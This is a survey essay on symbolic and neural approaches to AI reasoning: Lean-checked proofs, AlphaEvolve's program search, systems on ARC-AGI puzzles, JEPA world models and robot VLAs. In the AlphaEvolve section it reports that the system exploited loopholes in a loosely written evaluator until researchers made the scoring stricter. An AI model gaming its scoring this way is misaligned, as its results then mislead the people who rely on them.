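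*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend. The check found no errors, and it also confirmed a version of about 76,000 lines that Anthropic staff and Claude posted five days after the original. Mathematicians know that the theorem is true but do not yet have a full explanation they can read. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with three AI systems, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not yet prove.

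### AlphaEvolve

A proof is either complete or not, but an algorithm can be a little better than the last one, which gives a search something to climb. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, exploits this. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs any version and returns a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

1. It picks an earlier program from a database, together with a few others that scored well or took a different approach.
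2. It puts them in a prompt and asks an LLM to edit the chosen program.
3. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
4. Promising versions go into the database, where they can become the starting point for later edits.

The database keeps some variety on purpose, since a mediocre program may contain an idea that a later edit turns into a good one.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4-by-4 case with 49. AlphaEvolve's method also works when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix, so the reduction compounds. For matrices with about a million rows, the method can be applied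 ten times, which takes 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's ((48/49)¹⁰ ≈ 0.81). Theorists know methods whose number of multiplications grows even more slowly with matrix size, but these are faster only at impractical sizes.

The LLM produced the 48-multiplication method indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such methods numerically. The evaluator recorded how few multiplications each version of the program could reach with an exact answer. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. When DeepMind tested the system with parts removed, results got worse if the LLM had to start from the original program every time or if a smaller LLM did all the editing, so both the selection of earlier programs to build on and the strength of the model mattered.

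An evaluator is easier to exploit than a proof checker. When Terence Tao and three colleagues used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025, they found that it would use loopholes in a carelessly written evaluator, such as tolerance for small numerical errors. They had to make the scoring stricter before they could rely on the results.

### Discovery or certification

These results can be read as showing that the symbolic part was essential to discovery. This is clearly true of AlphaEvolve, whose evaluator determines which ideas are kept, and of AlphaProof, which used Lean to check every step. Without this feedback, neither system could distinguish progress from nonsense.

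For the research proofs of 2026, the evidence favours another reading, that a strong LLM made the discovery and the checker mainly certified it. The Navier–Stokes solution came before its formalisation, and more than half of OpenAI's manuscripts came without Lean code. The timing also supports this reading, since Lean dates from 2013 but an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis failed as recently as August. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes that attempt, in which Claude did improve a long-standing lower bound on the share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. Over the next three months, the mathematical ideas changed most, and perhaps the model and the amount of computing changed too.

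Certification is more valuable than it may sound, because even rare errors accumulate in a long proof. If each of the roughly 1.5 million definitions and results behind the Riemann proof had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, the chance that all were sound would be only about 23%. Without Lean, Alpöge would have had a quarter of a million pages that no referee could check. An agent that can verify a lemma before relying on it can also attempt longer arguments, so Lean may have helped the search as well as the final check. The public accounts don't show how much it helped the search. OpenAI released ten summaries of its model's reasoning, along with estimates of computing and the number of problems tried, but none of this isolates the effect of Lean. One way to measure that effect would be to give the same model the same open problems with and without Lean during the search.

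Checkers may have contributed most as a source of reward in training, before the search began. AlphaProof learned from proofs that Lean had accepted, and RLVR uses simpler checks in the same way. Some of the skill of a model trained this way can come from the checker, even if the model later works without it. But AI companies publish little about how they train their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell how much formal proof contributed to the 2026 results.

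Lean would have had nothing to check without the LLM, but its checking saved months of ordinary refereeing on the Navier–Stokes proof, and the Riemann proof might otherwise have remained an enormous unverified claim. In research mathematics, at least, the symbolic component looks like a very valuable addition to language models, and there is little sign of it replacing them.

### What can be stated formally

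Even within mathematics, writing a formal statement can take a lot of work. Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis, but a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib, according to Xena. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a known theorem whose original proof is extremely long. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what Axiom's proof establishes, and as of mid-November Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The proof is some evidence that the definitions are correct, since a misstated theorem is often false and so could not be proved.

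Some software also has exact requirements. According to the Lean website, Amazon's cloud division uses Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, its language for writing access rules. Program search applies to more problems than proof does, because it needs only a score, which can come from timing a program or running a simulation. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", in which he includes AI research.

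For much valuable work, people can state only some of the requirements. A program can check that a hospital's treatment plan avoids dangerous drug combinations and stays within safe doses, but it can't prove that the diagnosis is correct or that the patient would accept the side effects.

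## Symbolic search, small networks and language models on ARC puzzles

In an ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver has to find the rule, whereas a proof checker works with rules that people have written down. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in 2019 to test how well a system learns from a few examples. For years, LLMs did so badly on the puzzles that sceptics cited the results as evidence that general intelligence needs another approach. Researchers have now tried symbolic programs, small networks and LLMs on them, which allows a rough comparison.

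### The three versions

Each puzzle in the first two versions shows two to six pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver gets two tries at applying it to a new grid. In one puzzle from Liao and Gu's *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), the rule is to extend a green line until it reaches a red one, turning at walls. No two puzzles have the same rule, so programmers can't write the rules in advance and a network can't practise one rule thousands of times. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting and sameness.

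ARC-AGI-2 (2025) left out puzzles that brute-force search could solve, and most of its puzzles combine two or more rules. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaced the grid pairs with small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline, so it penalises wasted moves.

ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that, for ARC-AGI-2, this means at least two of the nine or ten people who typically tried each puzzle solved it within two attempts, not that the average score was 100%. In a separate study, crowd workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles of the first version. For the public games of ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*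 (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

### AlexNot's search for short programs

AlexNot contains no neural network. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe it as an experiment to find out what deep learning is missing by doing without it. AlexNot looks for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples. In its simplest form, this means minimising

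$$L(\text{program}) + L(\text{outputs}\mid\text{program})$$

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the length of the corrections needed to turn its output into the right answer. Suppose a puzzle has three output grids of 10 by 10 cells in ten possible colours. A program that simply lists every cell has a total of about 1,000 bits. A 60-bit program that reproduces all three grids exactly has a total of 60. A 40-bit program that gets five cells wrong needs about 11 more bits to locate and recolour each of them, for a total of about 97, so the 60-bit program is better. Solomonoff induction, the predictor inside AIXI, also gives more weight to shorter explanations.

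There are far too many possible programs to try them all, so AlexNot uses an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's, but without an LLM to make the edits. Hand-written pattern-matchers steer the search towards likely ideas. It ends with a range of plausible programs instead of one, which helps when the solver has two guesses.

AlexNot scored 13.33% on the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation, equivalent to 16 of its 120 puzzles. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of CPU time and cost $0.000035. AlexNot needs no training, but people had to supply its programming language and pattern-matchers, which contain a lot of knowledge about ARC puzzles. A variant recovers differential equations from noisy measurements, which is some evidence that the method can work outside grids.

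Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's Kaggle leaderboard. NVARC had won with 24%, but the two scores may come from different hidden puzzles, so the difference only roughly indicates how much AlexNot added. Case and Danger see AlexNot as an argument for hybrid systems, not for a return to purely symbolic AI.

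Liao and Gu applied the compression idea to a neural network with only 76,000 parameters. Their system, CompressARC, trains from scratch on each puzzle, adjusting its weights to describe that puzzle as briefly as possible. It uses no other puzzles for training, and it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

### Small networks and what drives their scores

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient published in June 2025, has 27 million parameters. It works in short bursts, during which a slow "planner" module and a fast "worker" module take turns updating a shared internal state. After each burst, the network outputs a complete answer grid and a score that determines whether it stops or refines the answer in another burst. Sapient said the brain inspired this hierarchy, and reported that the model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1.

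HRM learns from rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of 960 puzzles. These include the example pairs, but not the answers, from the puzzles it will be tested on. Each puzzle has an identification code, and at test time the network receives only the new grid and this code. It must already have stored the puzzle's rule in its weights, so it can't attempt a puzzle it wasn't trained on.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports an ablation of HRM, a set of experiments that change or remove one component at a time to find out which ones matter. The hierarchy mattered little, since an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 percentage points of HRM without any tuning. Refinement mattered much more. Allowing one round of it raised the score by 13 points, and going from one burst to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came during training,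 since training with up to 16 bursts raised the score by over 15 points even when the network had to answer in one.

ARC Prize also trained HRM on only the 400 evaluation puzzles, leaving out the other 560. HRM still scored 31%, compared with 41% originally, so most of its ability came from the examples in the puzzles it had to solve. This makes HRM a form of test-time training, closer to CompressARC than to a model with general reasoning skills.

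The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, kept the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's repeated refinement but dropped its hierarchy. A single network of 7 million parameters repeatedly updates a draft answer and a separate internal state. TRM scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Training took more than 48 hours on four H100 chips, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025). *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that about 11 points of TRM's ARC-AGI-1 score came from a majority vote over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, and that accuracy fell to zero when the model was given the wrong identification code for a puzzle.

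Recursion may not be essential either. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small ordinary transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on a single consumer graphics card. It roughly matched TRM, scoring 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Small networks have since improved a good deal. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard in 2026.

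### The rise of language models

Making pretrained models larger barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 for four years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). Then in December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute.

Scores dropped on ARC-AGI-2, where o3 managed just 3% in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Programs that call an LLM many times to improve its attempts soon did better. One had Grok-4 evolve written instructions for each puzzle and scored 29.4%, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). In December 2025 the startup Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another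 casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The systems differ enormously in cost and preparation. These are ARC-AGI-2 results with a published cost:

| System | Score and puzzle set | Cost per puzzle | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
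| AlexNot | 13.33%, public | $0.000035 | Hand-written language and pattern-matchers |
| HRM | 2%, semi-private | $1.68, including training | Training on the test puzzles' own examples |
| NVARC | 24%, private | $0.20 | A 4-billion-parameter network trained on synthetic puzzles |
| GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's program | 75%, public | Under $8 | LLM training, plus prompts and code for the task |

The LLM's price covers only its use, because OpenAI spreads the cost of training over all its customers. Building GPT-5.2 just to solve 120 puzzles would be extremely expensive. AlexNot is by far the best value for the puzzles it can solve, but extra computing may not help it solve the rest. Search gets harder very quickly as programs get longer, and most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine several rules.

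The 2026 contest showed that high scores no longer require a leading company's model. Entries had to run offline within limits on time and hardware. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private puzzles, and three other teams passed 85%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It used an open LLM with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on four fairly modest chips. Several agents independently wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another agent checked and revised their answers. Like AlexNot, this system searches for a program that explains the examples, but an LLM proposes the candidates.

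### Why scores are hard to compare

Anyone can download the **public** evaluation puzzles, so developers can tune a system to them, and they may be in an LLM's training data. ARC Prize does not publish the **semi-private** puzzles but has to send them to AI companies' servers when it tests closed models. Only contest entries that run without internet access are tested on the **private** puzzles. Chen's 91.25% and Astra's 95.8% therefore come from different conditions, and the gap between them is weak evidence of which system reasons better.

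The sets can also differ in difficulty. When ARC Prize tested HRM on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, HRM scored 32% instead of 41%. Some of that drop may reflect harder puzzles, because nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty. ARC Prize did match them for ARC-AGI-2. For ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, using the official setup, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard.

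On ARC-AGI-3, the software around the model can affect scores more than the choice of puzzles does. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. An adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows too long. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, according to Faisal, so the top-ranked model depends on the setup.

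GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and condensed its history. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that the same model scored 85.1% on these games inside an agent that writes a runnable simulation of each game and checks the simulation's predictions against what happens. The agent cost less than $20 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

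According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers general settings fair if every customer can use them, but rules out software custom-made for the benchmark. This is a sensible line for comparing models, but both kinds of score are informative. The standard score measures how well a model manages with a poor memory, and the adapted score better reflects how people use the product.

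OpenAI trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, and NVARC's developers generated large numbers of artificial puzzles for training. A hidden puzzle is less novel to a system that has practised on thousands of similar ones, though such training isn't cheating, since ARC Prize publishes training puzzles for this purpose. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) discusses the problem as overfitting that depends on a model's knowledge and can't be fully prevented by keeping the answers secret.

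### Whether the puzzles need another paradigm

In 2024 ARC Prize argued that deep learning should be combined with program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs that fit given examples. Later results partly support this. Scaling up pretraining had achieved little, and many of the best systems do write programs. But LLMs write those programs, so the puzzles are no longer evidence that systems built on language models cannot work out unfamiliar rules. In Genewein and colleagues' terms, long reasoning and RL look like an evolution of the paradigm, and that evolution was enough for these puzzles.

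GPT-6 Astra used symbols even without a tool for running code. In its notes on one game, it invented a compact algebraic shorthand for the positions of objects and the order of its moves, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, calls the result "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but cautions that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. The result supports the view that explicit symbols are useful for reasoning. It is weaker support for building a separate symbolic engine, since the LLM produced the notation itself and the system had no other component.

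The argument from sample efficiency remains more convincing. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed on average 52% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, but only after vast training. Vakde's transformer learned from about a thousand puzzles and AlexNot from none, so these systems are better suited to studying how much a system can learn from very little data. They are still weak evidence for a new architecture, because Vakde used a standard one.

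The games are also much tidier than most work, since their rules never change at random and each has a definite goal. ARC Prize says that Astra's success is real progress towards generalisation but does not make it AGI. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

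## Robot trials of latent world models, action models and symbolic planners

LeCun and other advocates of world models expect robotics to expose what language models lack, so trials on real robot arms are a fair test of their case. A robot handling a cup sees it through only one or two cameras, and the cup may slip, whereas the player of an ARC-AGI-3 game sees the whole state and a move always has the same effect. The world models these advocates favor do not learn by generating images, as Dreamer and Genie do. Their main rival is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which keeps a pretrained language model inside the robot's controller.

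### JEPA and the problem of collapse

LeCun proposed the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) in 2022, and his company, AMI Labs, is building on it. A JEPA has two networks. The encoder turns an image or video clip into a latent representation. The predictor takes the representation of what is visible and estimates the representation of what is missing, such as a covered patch or the next frame. For a robot, the predictor also receives the action, and training minimises

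$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert P(E(x_t),a_t)-E(x_{t+1})\rVert$$

Here *x* is the camera image, *a* is the robot's action, *E* is the encoder and *P* is the predictor. The loss compares two lists of numbers, neither of which has to preserve every pixel. If the encoder leaves out a lamp's flicker, the predictor doesn't have to predict it.

In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the term "JEPA world model" only for models that learn their predictions from this kind of loss alone. That excludes MuZero and Dreamer, which also learn from rewards. In an earlier experiment they cite, a JEPA model beat DreamerV3 at reaching goals when researchers withheld rewards. Withholding rewards favoured JEPA, which never uses them, but a robot in a kitchen doesn't receive rewards either.

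If the encoder outputs the same numbers for every image, the predictor can output those numbers too, and the loss is zero even though the representation contains no information. Researchers call this collapse. A model that predicts pixels can't reach zero error this way, because its targets are the real pixels.

One way to prevent collapse is to add a penalty when features hardly vary from image to image:

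$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max(0,\,1-\sigma_j)$$

Here *d* is the number of features, and σ is the standard deviation of one feature over a batch of images. An encoder with constant output has σ = 0 for every feature and gets the full penalty of 1. Designers usually add a second penalty for features that duplicate one another, since otherwise all the features could encode the same property, such as the brightness of the room.

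Meta's V-JEPA models instead take their targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder. After each training step, the copy's weights move a fraction of a percent towards the encoder's, but gradient descent never adjusts the copy directly. It therefore can't reduce the error by changing the prediction and the target together. The method works in practice, but it doesn't rule out a constant output, which would still give zero error.

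Many robot models avoid the problem by freezing an encoder that has already learned useful features. The encoder's outputs differ from image to image, so a predictor that always gave the same output would make large errors.

### Planning towards a picture

To set a task for such a robot, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner encodes the picture as *z_g* and looks for the sequence of *H* actions whose predicted end is closest to it:

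$$a^{*}=\arg\min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}}\lVert \hat z_{t+H}-z_g\rVert$$

Most of these planners use the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, then samples again around the best ones. Suppose the gripper has to move 12 cm to the right. The planner first samples random movements in all directions and predicts where each would lead. The best few might average 8 cm to the right, so the next round samples movements around 8 cm with less spread. After several rounds the samples cluster near 12 cm. The robot carries out the first action or two, takes a new picture and plans again, which corrects for some of the model's errors.

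Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) tested a latent world model on real robot arms. The researchers first trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, with no record of anyone's actions. They then used a small amount of robot video, less than 62 hours, to train V-JEPA 2-AC, a version that predicts the effects of actions. This version picked up and placed objects with Franka arms, a common research robot, in two laboratories that had contributed none of its training data. It had no reward and no practice at the task.

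V-JEPA 2-AC handled tasks in which every movement brings the scene closer to the goal image. Pick-and-place tasks also require movements away from the goal. To put a cup on a shelf, for example, the arm must first go down to the cup. According to *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, the planner managed such tasks only when people gave it extra images of the intermediate stages.

Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) replaced the extra pictures with a second world model that predicts further ahead in the same latent space. This higher-level model plans in macro-actions, each a compressed description of a sequence of ordinary movements, and its first predicted state becomes the goal for the lower-level model. Given only a picture of the final result, the two-level planner completed pick-and-place on a real Franka arm 70% of the time, while the single-level planner never did. The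 method also helped other latent world models in simulated maze and pushing tasks, where it needed as little as a third of the planning computation.

Planning in a hierarchy greatly reduces the number of sequences to search. With ten options at each of 12 steps, there are a trillion possible sequences. If a planner first chooses three stages, with ten options for each, and then plans four steps within each stage, there are only 1,000 + 3 × 10,000 = 31,000 possibilities. Real planners sample sequences instead of trying them all, but the number of possible sequences still grows in the same way. LeCun's example of a trip from New York to Paris relies on hierarchical planning, and the Franka result is the first good evidence that it works on a physical robot, though with only two levels and over a much shorter task.

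### A scaling law for robot world models

Part of the confidence in LLMs comes from scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more computing power. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law for latent world models. They froze an improved encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, and trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 public datasets. These covered 12 kinds of robot and 6,692 hours of activity, more than 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC had. The largest run used 9.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, less than a thousandth of what leading LLMs have used.

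The researchers tested each model on scenes it had not seen. It received the opening images and the robot's recorded actions, and predicted the next nine steps. The error *L* depends on the training computation *C*:

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{\,\alpha-\gamma\ln C}$$

*E* is the floor, the level of error that more computation of the same kind cannot reduce, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. In an ordinary scaling law γ is zero, and each tenfold increase in computation removes the same proportion of the error above the floor. When γ is above zero, that proportion changes as models grow. For DROID, a collection of recordings from real Franka arms, the fitted formula gives errors of about 0.29 at 10²⁰ operations, 0.26 at 10²¹ and 0.23 at 10²², with a floor of 0.218. The first tenfold increase removes 46% of the error above the floor and the second removes 58%. Little is then left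 to remove, so a third increase, to 10²³ operations, lowers the error only to 0.223.

Zholus and colleagues fitted the curve to models with up to 2 billion parameters and used it to predict the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. On DROID, the curve's predictions were off by 0.0006 on average, compared with 0.0020 for an ordinary power law. On scenes from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, the curve was off by 0.0014 and the power law by 0.0037. The test slightly favored the curve, because the researchers compared four formulas and chose the one that predicted these larger models best.

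The floor applies to one encoder, one collection of data and one way of training, not to JEPA in general. The researchers changed the last phase of training so that models predicted ten steps from their own outputs instead of two, and added sharper images. These changes lowered the floor, apparently because errors built up more slowly, and were a better use of computation beyond about 10²¹ operations. The researchers expect further progress to require more varied robot data, not just more parameters. This is a serious constraint because robot data is much harder to collect than text.

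Lower prediction error also led to better planning. In simulated kitchens, models trained with about 10²⁰ operations could move the gripper to a target, and those trained with about 3 × 10²⁰ could also carry a held object. Reaching around a coffee machine took between 10²¹ and 10²² operations, and models with fewer than 300 million parameters usually left the arm stuck on the wrong side. Models could push an object across the counter only at about 10²² operations, and those trials counted as successful if the object merely moved towards its target.

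Early in the project, predictors trained with the older V-JEPA 2 encoder often collapsed beyond a certain size, even though the encoder was frozen. V-JEPA 2.1 scored lower than V-JEPA 2 on a test of intuitive physics (58.8% against 66.0%), but it was far better at locating things in an image, scoring 47.9 against 24.4 at outlining objects. Zholus and colleagues suspect that this spatial detail matters most for robots. A robot has to locate the edge of a cup exactly to grip it, although LeCun is surely right that a model should ignore some detail.

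### How vision-language-action models work

A VLA takes the current camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put the bowl in the drawer", and outputs a short series of movements without such a search. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which already connects words such as "bowl" with what bowls look like, and train it on demonstrations. To record these, a person remotely operates the robot through the task, often hundreds of times, and the network learns to reproduce the movements.

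Some VLAs output movements as tokens, much as an LLM outputs words. Others start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a smooth movement, which helps avoid the errors caused by averaging demonstrations. If half the demonstrations pass a vase on the left and half on the right, the average path hits the vase, but a network that refines random numbers can produce a path on either side. The RoboJEPA predictor has a weakness related to averaging, since it outputs a single future even when an object could fall either way.

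Robots can learn delicate skills from demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist recalls expecting that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch. Physical Intelligence, the company behind the widely used π models, got robots to do both with cameras alone by adding more demonstrations. The same roboticist used to doubt that LLMs were useful to robots, since they could list the steps for making tea but not pick up the teapot. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are an attempt to add the ability to act.

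The newest VLAs control more of the robot's body and handle more awkward objects. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, coordinates a whole humanoid as it walks, crouches and handles things, whereas its predecessor mainly controlled the upper body, according to The Star's *Google unveils Gemini AI for robots struggling with dexterity* (2026). Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), published in November, presents its successor as the company's most capable VLA. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and measuring out liquid with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the kind of task, and the robot worked 20% to 30% faster, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. These figures are hard to interpret without the baseline,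 because a 100% rise could mean going from 45% to 90% or from 5% to 10%.

### RoboJEPA and two VLAs on a real arm

Zholus and colleagues tried RoboJEPA models of every size on a Franka arm, along with two π models. In each round of planning, RoboJEPA compared 4,096 sequences of five steps and used the best 20 to guide the next round. It ran 15 rounds for the first plan and ten for each later one, and carried out two actions before planning again. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes:

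| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 22 million parameters | Picture | 30 | 2 | 17 |
| RoboJEPA, 50 million | Picture | 30 | 8 | 13 |
| RoboJEPA, 100 million | Picture | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| RoboJEPA, 300 million | Picture | 37 | 18 | 17 |
| RoboJEPA, 1 billion | Picture | 50 | 24 | 10 |
| RoboJEPA, 2 billion | Picture | 43 | 40 | 31 |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion | Picture | 60 | 30 | 21 |
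| RoboJEPA, 8 billion | Picture | 67 | 50 | 27 |
| π₀-FAST | Text | 22 | 12 | 40 |
| π₀.₅ | Text | 5 | 0 | 53 |

Larger world models were clearly better at grasping and lifting. Small ones often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while large ones could recover from a bad approach. The trend is uncertain for pick-and-place. The researchers ran 30 episodes per task for each RoboJEPA model, so a score of 27% could reflect a true rate from about 14% to 44%.

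π₀.₅ completed 53% of pick-and-place tasks, which require grasping, but only 5% of tasks that required grasping alone. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the wording of the instructions caused the difference. The DROID recordings used to fine-tune the VLAs are mostly of pick-and-place, and words such as "lift" are rare in them. If that is the cause, the low grasping score reflects a weak link between words and movements more than a lack of skill.

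The researchers present the VLA scores as context, not as a direct comparison. RoboJEPA was given an image of the goal, while the VLAs were given a sentence. The VLAs had extra training on DROID alone, whereas RoboJEPA was trained on a mixture of datasets that included DROID. RoboJEPA's controller waited for each movement to finish and kept the gripper's orientation fixed, while the VLAs sent new joint commands 15 times a second.

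The goal picture may have given RoboJEPA a considerable advantage, because it shows exactly where the object should end up. The researchers made it by placing the object in the robot's gripper by hand and moving the robot through a set motion. People at home would find it easier to say "put the cup on the shelf" than to photograph the cup already there. RoboJEPA cannot use text, so a household version would need a language model or something similar to turn requests into goals. RoboJEPA also takes several seconds to plan, even with many GPUs.

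Terver and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2-AC beat Octo, an older VLA, at handling objects when people supplied pictures of the intermediate stages. But no matched comparison yet shows a latent world model beating a current VLA. The two can also work together, since a world model can predict the results of movements that another network proposes. Zholus and colleagues mention τ₀-VLA, which uses a world model to score possible subtasks before the robot attempts them.

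### Adding explicit plans

A VLA normally has to infer its progress through a long task from images. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives it a written plan instead. A fixed grammar splits the instruction into steps built from seven actions, such as pick, place, open and push. For example, "Put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it" becomes three steps: pick up the bowl, place it in the drawer, and close the drawer. The VLA receives the full instruction and the current step.

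The system moves to the next step only when a trained classifier and a simple rule both indicate that the current step is complete. After a pick, for example, the rule requires that the gripper has received a command to close and that its fingers are still some distance apart, since fingers that meet are holding nothing. For placing, the robot must have held something and then let go. The rule doesn't use the camera images, so a misleading view can't affect it, but it also can't check whether the gripper is holding the right object.

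Zhu and colleagues trained the system on only five demonstrations per task. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, it succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 71.2% for the same VLA without a plan. The gap was wider on long tasks, at 42.0% against 29.3%, but it could easily be chance, because the score without a plan had a standard error of 14.7 points. The evidence is better on a harder test with changed lighting, camera angles and wording, where the success rate over 1,200 variants was 51.8% with a plan and 45.4% without one.

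The plan also made trial and error more productive. Ordinary RL never succeeded in 640 attempts at the long tasks, so the VLA had nothing to learn from, while the version with a plan succeeded 195 times. On a real robot arm, the plan raised the success rate from 40% to 60%. It takes about 50 trials of each system to clearly distinguish a difference of that size from chance.

In other systems, a symbolic program works out the plan as well as keeping track of it. The task is described in a planning language that lists each action with its preconditions and effects. "Stack A on B", for instance, requires the robot to be holding A and the top of B to be clear. A vision-language model identifies the facts of the scene, and a search program then finds a sequence of legal actions. In *SYMBOLIZER* (2026), this method beat a vision-language model that planned directly by a wide margin on every simulated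 domain, including block-stacking and the Towers of Hanoi. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a similar gain on long household-style tasks, where models with 4 to 27 billion parameters did much better than larger ones that chose actions directly from images. The smaller models also used fewer tokens and observed the scene less often.

The Towers of Hanoi suits symbolic planning unusually well. The player moves a stack from one place to another, one piece at a time, without putting a larger piece on a smaller one, so a few lines of rules cover every legal move. Nobody can write such rules for folding a shirt, and a planner is much less useful on tasks like that.

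### General language models as robot controllers

An LLM without special robot training can also control a robot, but its success depends heavily on how much of the movement it has to work out itself. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team reported in July 2026 that LLMs mostly failed at controlling a robot's joints directly. They could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller or had simple tools for orienting themselves. They still needed a pretrained controller for humanoids.

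The AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tests leading LLMs by having them control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. In its November 2026 report, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. This is impressive for a general model, but a robot that failed this often would need constant supervision.

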